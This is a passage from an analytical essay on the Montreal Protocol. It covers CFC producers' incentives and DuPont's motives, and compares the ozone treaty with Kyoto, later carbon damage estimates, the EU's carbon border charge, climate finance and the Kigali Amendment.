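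The new market also looked better to the large producers than the old one. The American aerosol ban had left them with too many plants, and the real price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, well above the range DuPont gave in public. Only a few companies could make them, and each planned to specialise in certain compounds, which would limit competition. Buyers worried less about the price of the new chemicals than about having to scrap equipment early.

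### Profits from delay, and the tax

The same cap could also reward producers for holding back substitutes, as DeCanio warned. EPA gave the quotas free to existing producers and importers, in proportion to their 1986 business, so these companies would collect the transfer payments, a windfall EPA estimated at between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion up to 2000.

A one-year delay in the main substitutes would raise the higher figure by $2.7 billion, because CFCs would stay scarce for longer. If users quickly recycled and changed their processes, the same delay would bring producers only about $20 million. Producers therefore had a strong incentive to delay only if their customers had few other options.

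It was also greater for some companies than for others. The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) show that DuPont held 46% of the American CFC quotas and the smallest domestic producer 4%. Suppose the windfall is $500 million a year, and a new substitute would earn its maker $100 million but end the windfall. DuPont would give up $230 million to earn $100 million, while the small producer would give up only $20 million. DuPont would still have reason to introduce the substitute if it expected a rival to do so, since it would then lose the windfall anyway.

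DeCanio thought the producers might be able to prevent such a race. Their joint programme to test substitutes for toxicity saved money, but it also let each company watch the others' progress. The companies could delay the substitutes by agreeing that more tests were necessary.

He and others proposed a fee on CFC production to remove the temptation. Users would pay no more as long as the fee was smaller than the windfall. If a CFC costs $1.50 a kilogram to make and scarcity raises its price to $7, a $4 fee cuts the producer's gain from $5.50 to $1.50, but the price stays at $7 because supply and demand have not changed. A fee above $5.50 would make production unprofitable at that price, so output would fall below the cap and the price would rise.

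Producers objected that they needed the windfall to pay for research. Sobotka, another analyst EPA cited, answered that research on substitutes had cost about $30 million in 1987, a tiny fraction of the expected gain. The Federal Trade Commission economists added that a company or its bank will finance a promising product with or without a windfall. They preferred auctioning the quotas to charging a fee, because EPA would have to know each producer's costs to set the right fee.

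Congress chose a tax, which environmental groups had urged. The 1995 rate of $5.35 a pound was, adjusted for inflation, about the highest price DuPont had forecast in 1987 for HFC-134a, so the tax alone could make CFC-12 as expensive as its replacement.

There is little sign that producers delayed. ICI and DuPont were selling HFC-134a by the early 1990s, about when EPA had expected. DeCanio could still be right, because the tax and the accelerated phase-out both made delay less profitable.

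### Cleaning circuit boards without CFCs

Electronics companies used CFC-113 to wash off flux, the residue that soldering leaves on a circuit board. DuPont hoped to sell them a new solvent that would work in the same machines, but many did not wait for it. In January 1988, after a year of research in anticipation of the treaty, AT&T announced a cleaner made with terpenes, compounds found in orange peel and pine trees. Willi and colleagues report that it could replace half of all CFC-113 use within a year. In 1990 Digital Equipment Corporation let anyone use its patented water-based process for free. Other firms changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

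An environmental manager at one electronics company told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that the firm preferred to move at its own pace. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

Dugoua counts these substitutes only when a patent also mentions one of her 14 molecules, so her study misses some of the innovation that followed the treaty. The electronics case also gives the first view some support, because the ingredients were familiar. However, engineers still had to show that a board washed in terpenes would work as reliably as one washed in CFC-113, and few firms would pay for that while CFC-113 was cheap and legal. Military specifications were another obstacle until the armed forces stopped requiring ozone-depleting substances.

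Other users found quick solutions. In May 1988, American food packagers agreed to replace CFC-12 with HCFC-22 and hydrocarbons within a year. In January 1989, car makers, equipment manufacturers and the EPA announced unpatented machines for recycling refrigerant, which halved emissions from servicing car air conditioners.

A solution found in one factory helps the ozone layer much more if others copy it. In 1988 Tolba, the UN Environment Programme's head, organised four expert panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, to advise the parties. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), he let industry experts take part and published the findings without political censorship. The technology panel, which later merged with the economics panel, had separate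 committees for solvents, foams, refrigeration and other uses. Engineers from competing companies compared methods on these committees, and their reports showed governments which cuts had become feasible.

This arrangement also made the parties less dependent on the CFC producers. If a producer said that nothing could replace CFC-113, an electronics engineer who had already replaced it could correct the claim. Andersen helped found the technology panel, so he is not a neutral judge of its work. No one has measured how much the panels sped up the phase-out.

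### Did science or profit move DuPont?

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. In 1975 it promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. It seemed to keep that promise in March 1988. An international panel, on which McFarland had served, reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont's managers decided to end CFC production entirely. One company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

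Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, are sceptical. In their account, the important decision came in 1986, when DuPont had already considered what higher-priced substitutes could earn. By 1988 managers also knew that the new findings would bring stricter rules. An early announcement would win public credit and show customers that they needed to hurry. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in the MIT Sloan Management Review, later quoted Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, giving a similar account of the business: "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

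Critics go further and treat the 1975 promise as a way to buy time. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, quotes a trade magazine in which the company's chairman dismissed the ozone theory as "a science fiction tale" weeks after the advertisement.

Profit alone does not explain the timing of DuPont's support. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s, and a cap in 1980 would also have raised their price, yet DuPont helped organise the industry's opposition when EPA proposed one that year. By 1986 DuPont's own scientists were forecasting serious ozone loss, the Antarctic hole had alarmed the public, and Steed expected strict American rules unless industry acted first. US producers had already lost about 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European companies kept selling. DuPont made its support for the treaty conditional on assurances that this would not happen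 again.

The most plausible reading is that science and the threat of American rules determined when DuPont acted, and that its commercial prospects determined which rules it supported. Until 1988 the company held that the evidence justified limiting CFC production but not cutting it immediately, and it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. In 1990 it fought limits on HCFCs, which it hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs. A year later its executives cited new ozone measurements when they urged EPA to speed up the CFC phase-out.

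## Where does the analogy with greenhouse gases break down?

DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, and the United States stood to gain from cutting them whatever other countries did. Neither condition clearly holds for carbon dioxide. Some differences between the two problems are as large as critics of the analogy say. Others result from how governments wrote the Kyoto Protocol, or depend on estimates of climate damage that economists have since revised.

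### What the United States stood to gain

Economists often describe cross-border pollution as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Suppose two countries can each cut pollution at a cost of $6 billion, and each cut brings both countries $4 billion in benefits. If both cut, each pays $6 billion, receives $8 billion and ends up $2 billion ahead. If only one cuts, it loses $2 billion and the other gains $4 billion without paying anything. Each country is therefore better off not cutting, whatever the other does, so neither cuts and neither gains anything. A treaty that bound both to cut would gain each of them $2 billion.

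Sunstein argues that the ozone problem did not have this structure. The table shows the net benefit to the United States in billions of 1985 dollars, based on EPA's 1988 figures.

| Ozone | Other countries cut | Other countries do not cut |
|---|---|---|
| US cuts | 3,554 | 1,352 |
| US does not cut | no estimate | 0 |

Sunstein gives no figure for the case in which other countries cut CFCs and the United States did not. Joining them would have been worthwhile if American cuts added more to the benefit than the $21 billion they cost. That cost is 0.6% of the treaty's total benefit of $3,575 billion, and the United States had accounted for nearly half the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. So cutting was almost certainly the better choice for the United States whether or not other countries did too.

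For the Kyoto Protocol, Sunstein uses estimates that the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer published in 2000. The estimates are in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Kyoto | Other parties comply | Other parties do not comply |
|---|---|---|
| US complies | −313 | −325 |
| US does not comply | up to 12 | 0 |

Complying with the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion. It would have brought the country $12 billion in benefits if everyone complied, and roughly nothing if the United States complied alone. Even with full compliance, the benefit-cost ratio was about 0.04, compared with 170 for the Montreal Protocol. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the United States was better off staying out whether or not others complied. But unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, full compliance would have left it worse off than having no treaty, so binding the parties more tightly would not have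 helped.

By these estimates, the world as a whole also lost, with benefits of $96 billion and costs of at least $217 billion. The benefits were small because Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The treaty required industrial countries to cut their emissions to slightly below 1990 levels and set no limits for developing countries.

The cost of the Kyoto Protocol was very uncertain. Nordhaus and Boyer put it at $91 billion for the United States if countries could trade emission permits worldwide and $852 billion if they could not trade at all. Public estimates were even further apart. An early analysis by the Clinton administration predicted that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to a family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study predicted a total cost of $2,700 a year per household. Sunstein considers the industry figure wildly inflated.

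EPA used a 2% discount rate, which favoured the ozone treaty, and Sunstein concedes that a lower rate would greatly increase the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. But the benefit-cost ratio for ozone was still about 12 to 1 at a 6% rate, so the discount rate cannot explain most of the gap between ozone and greenhouse gases.

### Magraw's objections

Magraw calls cost-benefit analyses of Kyoto "so speculative and incomplete as to be meaningless". Scientists could not say, for example, how likely the Gulf Stream was to shut down or how much warming clouds would add or prevent. Kyoto was also meant to be the first of several agreements. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until industrial countries showed they would cut their own emissions, so an analysis of Kyoto alone leaves out any later cuts it might have made possible.

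This is a good reason not to treat $12 billion as the full value of joining, though no one knows what later cuts American membership would have brought. Magraw goes too far when he says that cost-benefit analysis cannot account for externalities, the harms that market prices leave out. Skin cancer from CFCs was an externality, and EPA's 1988 analysis consisted largely of valuing it.

Magraw also doubts that such figures shaped American policy. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation and environmental treaties, and a George W. Bush administration with close ties to the oil industry. He points out that the Senate never voted on Kyoto because neither Bill Clinton nor Bush submitted it.

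The 95-to-0 Senate vote that Sunstein cites was on a resolution passed months before negotiators finished the treaty. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or that set no limits for developing countries in the same period. Magraw is right about the procedure, but the vote still shows that senators cared about what a treaty would cost and which other countries would act, and that is nearly enough to support Sunstein's argument.

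### Newer estimates of damage and cost

The Kyoto figures are now of historical interest. Economists usually express climate damage as the social cost of carbon, the present value of the worldwide harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The domestic cost of carbon is the part that falls on one country.

The Ink's *The case for climate unilateralism* illustrates the conventional view with the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. The law costs Americans roughly $80 per tonne of emissions avoided. Each avoided tonne saves the world $200, but only about $40 of that goes to Americans, so the United States loses about $40 a tonne by acting alone. If five economies of that size each cut one tonne, each would pay $80 and gain $200 (5 × $40). Unlike Kyoto, this is a true prisoner's dilemma, which a binding agreement could solve.

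Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, dispute the $40 figure. Earlier studies mostly estimated damage by comparing a country's output with its own temperature. Bilal and Känzig instead used natural swings in global average temperature between 1960 and 2019, caused by events such as El Niño. They found that a rise of 1°C eventually reduced output per person by more than 10% in both the United States and the European Union. They attribute the difference to extreme weather such as heat waves, droughts and storms, which is closely linked to global temperature but only weakly to local temperature.

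A newer estimate of worldwide harm includes damage to the ocean. Researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography found that this raises the social cost of carbon from $51 to $97 (Jacobo, 2026, *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change*). The table compares the estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Damage to the US per tonne | Damage to the world per tonne |
|---|---|---|
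| Local temperature | $22 | – |
| Conventional example in The Ink | $40 | $200 |
| Existing estimate plus ocean damage | – | $97 |
| Global temperature | $226 | $1,367 |

Bilal and Känzig compared damage with cost using a marginal abatement cost curve from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group. Some cuts in electricity and transport already cost nothing, so the United States would make them even if warming did no harm, eliminating 23% of its emissions. Capturing carbon dioxide from the air costs more than $240 a tonne. The United States would gain by cutting about 30% of its emissions on its own under the low damage estimate, and 86% under the high one. The figures for the European Union are similar, though based on the American cost curve.

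If the high estimate is right, large economies have a reason to act alone, much as the United States did in 1987. But the margin is much smaller, with a benefit of $226 for a cost of $80, or about 3 to 1. The estimate also depends on 60 years of data from two economies, and it implies that warming of 2°C between 2024 and 2100 would cut output in half. Bilal and Känzig themselves advise caution because the statistical uncertainty is large.

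Much of the damage also comes late. Marshall Burke and colleagues estimate that a tonne emitted in 1990 had caused about $180 of harm by 2020 and will cause another $1,840 by 2100, according to *$10 Trillion in Carbon Cost?*, an article on their 2026 paper in *Nature*. So, as with ozone, the size of the benefit depends heavily on how much weight analysts give to the future. But in EPA's tests of the ozone treaty, the benefits exceeded the costs under every assumption. For climate, published damage estimates range from well below the cost of many measures to well above it.

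### The size of the job

CFCs went into a limited set of products, and the EPA could divide their use into 74 applications. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, heating, factories and cleared forests, and other greenhouse gases come from livestock, rice fields, landfills and fertiliser. Burning fossil fuels produces more than 95% of American carbon dioxide emissions.

A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. Industrial countries consumed about 740,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1990. At $4.62 a kilogram, the Canadian study's estimate for replacing refrigerants, eliminating all of it would cost $3.4 billion a year. The United States alone emitted almost 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2004, according to Sunstein. At $80 a tonne, eliminating that would cost about $480 billion a year. A tonne of carbon dioxide is much cheaper to avoid than a tonne of CFC, but there are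 thousands of times as many tonnes. (In practice some would cost nothing and others far more than $80.)

Magraw argues that the number of activities that emit greenhouse gases can paralyse policymakers. It also means that more industries, unions and regions have something to lose. A coal-fired power station built today may run for 40 or 50 years, so a government that delays is committed to decades of emissions unless it pays to close the plant early. CFC equipment also lasted a long time, but a refrigerator or a car air conditioner is much easier to replace than a power grid.

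The best-supported difference is scale. A 50% error in estimating the cost of the CFC phase-out would have mattered little to the American economy, while a similar error about fossil fuels could amount to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This doesn't prove that the costs of cutting emissions exceed the benefits, since climate damage is also large.

### Who owns the substitutes

The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) includes this among the conditions that made ozone "unusually favorable" for a treaty.

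A coal company has no comparable advantage in making solar panels. Its main asset is coal in the ground, which loses value if customers switch. Car makers and power companies are in between, since they can sell electric cars or build wind farms but may lose ground to new competitors. American companies mostly opposed Kyoto, and few of them could expect to profit from it as DuPont expected to profit from HFC-134a.

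Barrett also thought that incremental innovation had been enough for ozone but that climate change would require breakthroughs. He proposed a separate treaty to fund research, modelled on the group of governments that pays for the ITER fusion reactor. This difference has narrowed since 2009. The Environmental Defense Fund's cost curve suggests that part of the American power and transport systems could now switch to substitutes at no extra cost. Eliminating the last part of the emissions would require direct air capture or substitute fuels, which are still expensive.

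### Who is harmed, and how visibly

A treaty is easiest to reach when the countries that cause the most harm also suffer the most from it. This was nearly true of ozone depletion. The largest users of CFCs were rich countries where many people had fair skin, which raises the risk of skin cancer. Sunstein suggests that countries whose people mostly have darker skin had less to gain, which may help explain why they wanted payment.

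Climate change looked quite different from ozone depletion in the estimates available to Sunstein. The table covers the five largest emitters at the time and is based on figures compiled by Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. Orszag was then director of the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses policy for the US Congress, and Dinan was its climate adviser.

| | Share of world emissions, 2000 | Loss from 2.5°C of warming (share of GDP) | Income per person |
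|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.6% | 0.45% | $44,970 |
| China | 14.7% | 0.22% | $2,010 |
| European Union | 14.0% | 2.83% | $34,149 |
| Russia | 5.7% | −0.65% (a gain) | $5,780 |
| India | 5.6% | 4.93% | $820 |

The two biggest emitters had little to lose from climate change. India had the most to lose but was the least able to afford action. Only the European Union both faced serious damage and had a high income, which fits its greater enthusiasm for the Kyoto Protocol.

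Orszag and Dinan agree with Sunstein that governments respond to what they expect to gain and lose, but argue that these damage figures leave out much of the reason for acting. Nordhaus and Boyer represented a catastrophe as a single probability of losing 25% of world income, then spread the expected loss across countries. A 2% chance of that loss, for example, becomes a certain loss of 0.5% of income. This hides the risk that makes people want insurance. People buy fire insurance even though it costs more than their average loss, because they could not bear to lose the house. A catastrophe in one region would also affect others through trade and migration, so no large country could count on escaping it.

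Magraw similarly thinks the idea of winners and losers stops making sense if ocean currents shift. Bilal and Känzig's results also weaken the table, because they show comparable damage in the United States and the European Union, where the older figures differ by a factor of six. The mismatch between emitters and victims may therefore be smaller than Sunstein believed, at least among rich countries.

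The two problems also differ in visibility. Sunstein emphasises that people could easily picture skin cancer and a hole in the earth's protective shield. Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before the government banned CFCs in most of them, though this took little sacrifice. In 2006, by contrast, Americans ranked climate change ninth among environmental problems, well below damage to the ozone layer, and most opposed higher taxes on petrol and electricity to reduce it. The polls are old, but protecting the ozone layer still requires less sacrifice, since people do not have to change how they travel or heat their homes.

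### How the ozone treaty kept countries in

The Montreal Protocol also has a means of enforcement that climate treaties lack. It bans parties from trading with non-parties in ozone-depleting substances or products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Under the original plan, governments would also consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. Experts concluded that this was impractical, and the parties never adopted it.

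Barrett considers the trade ban the most important reason for the treaty's success. Suppose a country earns $100 million a year from exporting refrigerators, spread evenly across the world market, and would have to spend $30 million a year to comply with the treaty. If the parties make up 20% of the market, staying out costs the country $20 million in lost exports, so it stays out. If they make up 40%, staying out costs $40 million, so it joins. Its market then closes to the remaining non-parties, which gives the next country a stronger reason to join. Once nearly every country has joined, none gains by leaving, which makes the agreement self-enforcing.

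A threat to restrict trade works only if other countries believe it. Governments often hesitate to carry out such a threat because restricting trade usually hurts their own country. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had a reason to follow through, because without a ban factories could move to non-parties and sell their CFC refrigerators back to the parties, which economists call leakage. Barrett notes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, which he takes as evidence that the threat was credible.

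The Multilateral Fund made the threat of a trade ban easier to defend. Its payments left developing countries that joined no worse off than before, while the ban made staying out worse than joining. Without the payments, poor countries could have called the ban coercion by the countries that had caused the problem. The money was also essential to bringing in India and China. Their large home markets made them less dependent on exports, so the trade ban alone does not explain why they joined.

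The Kyoto Protocol had no enforcement comparable to the Montreal Protocol's. A party that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a looser limit for that period or refuse to take part, and any binding penalty required an amendment that it could decline to ratify. The other penalty was a ban on selling or buying permits, which would also have hurt the countries trading with it. In 2009 Canada expected its emissions to exceed its limit by about 29%. Two years later it announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it faced no penalty.

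### Carbon at the border

An inspector can test a refrigerator for CFC-12, but the carbon dioxide emitted in making a steel beam does not stay in the beam. Two identical beams from the same country can differ greatly in emissions if one mill uses coal power and the other hydropower. Most carbon emissions from making traded goods therefore pose the same problem as goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which the ozone experts considered impractical to control.

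Barrett also argues that trade restrictions affect only the goods a country exports, while most of its emissions may come from electricity, heating and transport at home. A government would be unlikely to overhaul all of these sectors to protect its steel exports. He concludes that trade measures could enforce an agreement about steel or aluminium but not a limit on a country's total emissions.

The European Union is now testing how far such measures can go with its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which makes importers pay for the emissions released in making certain goods. Charging began on 1 January 2026 and covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, according to S&P Global. The rate follows the price of permits in the EU's carbon market and was €75.36 a tonne in the first quarter. Importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports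 in February 2027, according to the European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026).

For 1,000 tonnes of steel whose production caused 2,000 tonnes of emissions, the full charge at that price would be about €151,000. Importers pay only a small part of this at first, because the EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it withdraws free permits from its own producers. They can also deduct any carbon price paid in the exporting country, which gives foreign governments a reason to introduce one and keep the revenue.

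The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) suggests that measuring carbon in a few bulk materials is feasible but difficult. Anyone who imports no more than 50 tonnes a year of steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement is exempt. The EU chose this threshold to keep at least 99% of the emissions from covered goods in the scheme, according to HSF Kramer's *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM*. The law firm still calls the rules "exceedingly complex".

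Charging only for raw materials creates a new kind of leakage, since a company can avoid the charge on steel by importing a finished machine. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 products further down the supply chain from 2028 (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). Silva's *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (2026) reports that the deal also includes an emergency brake for price spikes and still needs formal adoption.

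Unlike the ozone trade ban, CBAM charges for emissions instead of closing the market, so a foreign producer can pay the charge and keep exporting, or send its cleanest steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere. One bloc also adopted CBAM on its own, while governments agreed on the ozone restrictions together. Barrett warned in 2009 that a similar measure in an American bill would lack legitimacy and could start a trade war. CBAM may protect European industry from leakage and encourage carbon pricing abroad, but it does not make participation in a climate treaty self-enforcing.

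### Paying poorer countries

Donors pledged about $4.7 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, between 1991 and 2023. In 2024 governments set a goal of at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035. At that rate, the total pledged to the ozone fund would last less than a week. Climate finance also includes loans and private money, and pays for adapting to warming, but adjusting for these differences would not bring the two sums close. Climate finance would therefore be a noticeable expense even for donors that gave little thought to their ozone contributions.

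Sunstein suggests paying China to cut emissions, perhaps by giving it generous permits in a worldwide trading system. Orszag and Dinan reply that this would defeat his purpose. If China received enough permits to cover all its expected growth, it could sell any it did not need, while countries such as the United States would receive fewer permits and have to buy more. The deal would look better to China but worse to the United States, which on Sunstein's figures already had too little to gain.

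The method of payment also affects how much industrial countries pay. Suppose a developing country can cut three tonnes of emissions, at costs of $10, $20 and $30. A fund that pays the incremental cost of each cut spends $60. In a permit market, all three tonnes sell at the price of the most expensive one, so buyers pay $90 and the sellers keep $30 as profit. Barrett argues that industrial countries would respond to this higher bill by agreeing only to weak targets. A fund avoids the extra expense if its staff can work out what each project costs. The Multilateral Fund could do this for a foam factory, but estimating the incremental cost of a different electricity system is much harder.

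### What Kyoto left out

Several of these differences come from the treaties rather than the gases. Barrett mainly argues that Kyoto's negotiators adopted the most visible part of the Montreal Protocol, national targets with deadlines, without the arrangements that made the targets work.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of limits | Permanent | Five years |
| What the limits cover | Production and consumption | Emissions inside each country |
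| Developing countries | Same end point, later deadlines | No limits |
| Payments to them | Agreed incremental costs | Credits for individual projects |
| Consequence of staying out | Loss of trade | None |

A company that spends ten years developing a cleaner process needs to know that customers will still want it afterwards, and a limit that expires after five years does not guarantee that they will. Barrett does not think governments could have made Kyoto's limits permanent. If the hoped-for technology failed to appear, meeting the limits would cost more than it was worth, and no one would believe that governments would enforce them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could set permanent limits because expert panels had examined each use of the chemicals and reported what could replace them.

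Charles Sabel and David Victor make a related argument in *Fixing the Climate* (2022), with more emphasis on those panels. In their view, the treaty worked because engineers and regulators solved problems one industry at a time and governments adjusted the rules as they learned. They want climate policy to copy that process.

Barrett proposes separate agreements for particular gases and industries. Aluminium is his best example. When he wrote, twelve countries made 82% of the world's supply, ten companies made more than half, and the industry used only two smelting technologies. A treaty could require every smelter to use the cleaner one, pay developing countries' extra costs, and ban imports of aluminium from countries that stayed out. Producers in member countries would support the ban because it would protect them from cheaper competitors. Another candidate is the production of adipic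 acid, an ingredient of nylon, because factories in developed countries had already voluntarily cut their nitrous oxide emissions by 90%. His first choice was HFCs, which governments have since added to the Montreal Protocol.

Barrett concedes that this approach would cost more than an ideal economy-wide scheme, because it cannot shift cuts from an industry where they are expensive to one where they are cheap. He considers the extra cost reasonable for an agreement that governments can enforce. But the industries that best fit his model produce a small share of emissions. For coal-fired power, the largest source, he suggests a standard for each plant, which governments would write into domestic law and which would take effect only when enough of them had ratified it. He accepts that trade restrictions, the feature he thinks mattered most in the ozone treaty, could not enforce such a standard.

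### Did ozone look easy beforehand?

Supporters of the analogy can also argue that the ozone problem seems simple only in hindsight, and that there was once a strong case that a treaty was impossible. Early attempts at international cooperation failed completely, and talks were still at a stalemate in 1984. In 1982 some members of the American delegation said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned aerosols in the 1970s. European industry predicted heavy job losses, and in 1987 most substitutes were still years from the market.

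The argument is sound for technology and politics. Analysts who dismiss a climate agreement because substitutes are missing or industry is opposed would have been wrong to dismiss the ozone agreement on the same grounds. The argument is weaker on cost. Even in 1987, Moore's highest estimate for a freeze and a 20% cut was only $13 billion. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate for Kyoto was 25 times as high, and that treaty would barely have slowed the warming.

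## What happened when the Protocol was turned on greenhouse gases themselves?

CFCs trap heat as well as destroying ozone, so the Montreal Protocol has slowed global warming since 1989, although governments did not sign it for that reason. In 2016 they extended it to HFCs, which trap heat but do not destroy ozone. The Protocol therefore has its own record as a climate treaty, but only for a small group of industrial gases.

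### How much warming the CFC phase-out avoided

Over a century, a tonne of CFC-12 warms the climate about as much as 10,720 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Multiplying tonnes of the gas by this ratio, called its global warming potential, converts them to tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. On this measure, Norman, DeCanio and Fan (2007), in *Opportunities and Challenges for the 20th Anniversary of the Montreal Protocol*, calculated that the treaty had already cut emissions by about five times as much as meeting Kyoto's first target would. Kyoto's target is a modest standard, however, because meeting it would have prevented little warming.

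Scientists estimate the avoided warming in three steps. They first assume how fast emissions would have grown without controls. They then use the lifetimes of the gases to work out how much would have built up in the air and how much extra heat it would have trapped, in watts per square metre. Finally, they convert that heat into a temperature and subtract the result for the world with controls. For example, if the CFCs kept out of the air by the treaty would have trapped an extra 1.5 watts per square metre by 2050, and each watt per square metre raises the temperature by about 0.5°C in that time, the treaty avoided about 0.75°C of warming.

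The first step explains most of the spread in published results.

| Source | Assumed world without controls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guus Velders and colleagues, 2007 | No Montreal Protocol | Warming delayed by 7–12 years |
| Same study | No action since 1974, emissions growing 3% a year | 13–18 years |
| Same study | No action since 1974, emissions growing 7% a year | 31–45 years |
| Official scientific assessment, 2022 | Uncontrolled growth of 3–3.5% a year | 0.5–1°C avoided by mid-century |
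| Paul Young and colleagues, 2021 | CFC levels rising throughout the century | 2.5°C avoided by 2100 |

Between 1974 and 2010, growth of 3% a year would have multiplied emissions by 2.9, and growth of 7% by 11.4.

The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, a Washington group that campaigns for faster cuts, quotes the highest of these results. Its *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) credits the phase-outs with delaying warming by up to 45 years. That figure assumes 7% growth and includes the effects of the consumer boycotts and aerosol bans of the 1970s. The underlying study's figure for the Protocol is 7 to 12 years.

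IGSD also states that the treaty is on course to avoid 2.5°C of warming by 2100. In Young's model, about a third of this, 0.85°C, arises indirectly, because strong ultraviolet radiation damages plants and they absorb less carbon dioxide. The effect is plausible, but the radiation levels in the simulation are far above anything botanists have observed in nature. Like EPA's forecast of skin cancers, the 2.5°C figure rests on the assumption that governments would have taken no action for a century as the damage grew. The range of 0.5–1°C by mid-century is safer to quote, though the 2022 assessment calls the scenario behind it "extreme".

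All these figures are also uncertain because ozone is itself a greenhouse gas. When CFCs destroy it in the stratosphere, they cancel part of their own warming. In climate models, that part has generally been modest. According to some recent estimates, it could be much larger, in which case the treaty avoided less warming than most accounts suggest.

### Weighing ozone and climate together

HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in cars and refrigerators, has a global warming potential of about 1,430, so a kilogram of it causes roughly 13% as much warming as a kilogram of CFC-12. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, a policy paper, puts the warming from HFCs at about a tenth of the Protocol's climate benefit. The first phase-out was still a large gain for the climate, but it created a growing market for HFCs.

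The Protocol's limits counted only harm to ozone, and Kyoto's limits excluded every gas the Protocol covered. A government choosing between a refrigerant that slightly depletes ozone and one that warms the climate more had no common scale for comparing them. DeCanio and Norman (2007) proposed such a scale in *An Economic Framework for Coordinating Climate Policy with the Montreal Protocol*. They thought the benefits of both policies were too hard to value directly, so they inferred prices from what governments were already spending. They called this "political willingness to pay".

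Their method plots each project by the ozone damage and the greenhouse gas emissions it avoids per dollar, and draws a line between the going rates for each. A project is worth funding if it lies on or above the line, which is the same as this test:

ozone price × weighted tonnes avoided + carbon price × tonnes of CO₂ equivalent avoided ≥ cost

Norman and colleagues put a price on both the ozone and climate benefits of a project. For ozone, they used about $47,600 per tonne weighted by ozone-depleting power. That was at the expensive end of the Multilateral Fund's projects, for which it typically paid $8,300 to $10,000. For carbon, they used an average of $7.66 a tonne. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and avoids one weighted tonne of CFC and 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The ozone benefit is worth $47,600 and the climate benefit $76,600. Neither would justify the cost alone,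 but together they come to $124,200. At an ozone price of $9,000, the total falls to $85,600, which is less than the project costs.

This sensitivity is a weakness, because the line combines a near-maximum price for ozone with an average price for carbon. The units also differ, since a Fund project permanently ends a yearly use of the chemical while a carbon permit covers one tonne once. Norman and colleagues therefore multiplied permit prices by 20 years to make them comparable. They describe the carbon end of the line as "somewhat arbitrary". More fundamentally, the method takes current spending as the measure of what protection is worth, so it will recommend too little if governments spend too little on the climate.

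DeCanio and Norman's main example was the refrigerant in large cooling units. HCFC-123 has a small ozone-depleting power, 0.012 on the treaty's scale, while HFC-134a has essentially none. But units that run on HCFC-123 can use up to 13.5% less energy than the best alternatives and leak very little. Suppose a unit leaks 100 kilograms of HCFC-123 over its life but saves 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide from power stations. At the prices above, the ozone damage costs about $57 and the climate benefit is worth about $11,500. Owners could also cancel the ozone damage by destroying old CFCs, since destroying one tonne of CFC-11 offsets about 83 tonnes of HCFC-123.

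The American Standard Foundation helped pay for this research, and at the time the American Standard company owned Trane, the leading maker of HCFC-123 cooling units. That connection is a reason to check the efficiency figure, though the harm to the ozone layer is so small that a much lower saving would justify the same choice. Governments did not adopt the scheme. In September 2007 they instead brought forward the HCFC phase-out and asked the Fund to favour substitutes that do less harm to the climate.

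### The Kigali Amendment

By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, as companies used HFCs to replace CFCs and HCFCs and more people bought air conditioners. On 15 October that year, after seven years of negotiations, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to limit HFCs under the Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the tenth anniversary, explains that substitutes already existed for many uses, which made limits on production and consumption a better tool than the emission targets of the climate treaties.

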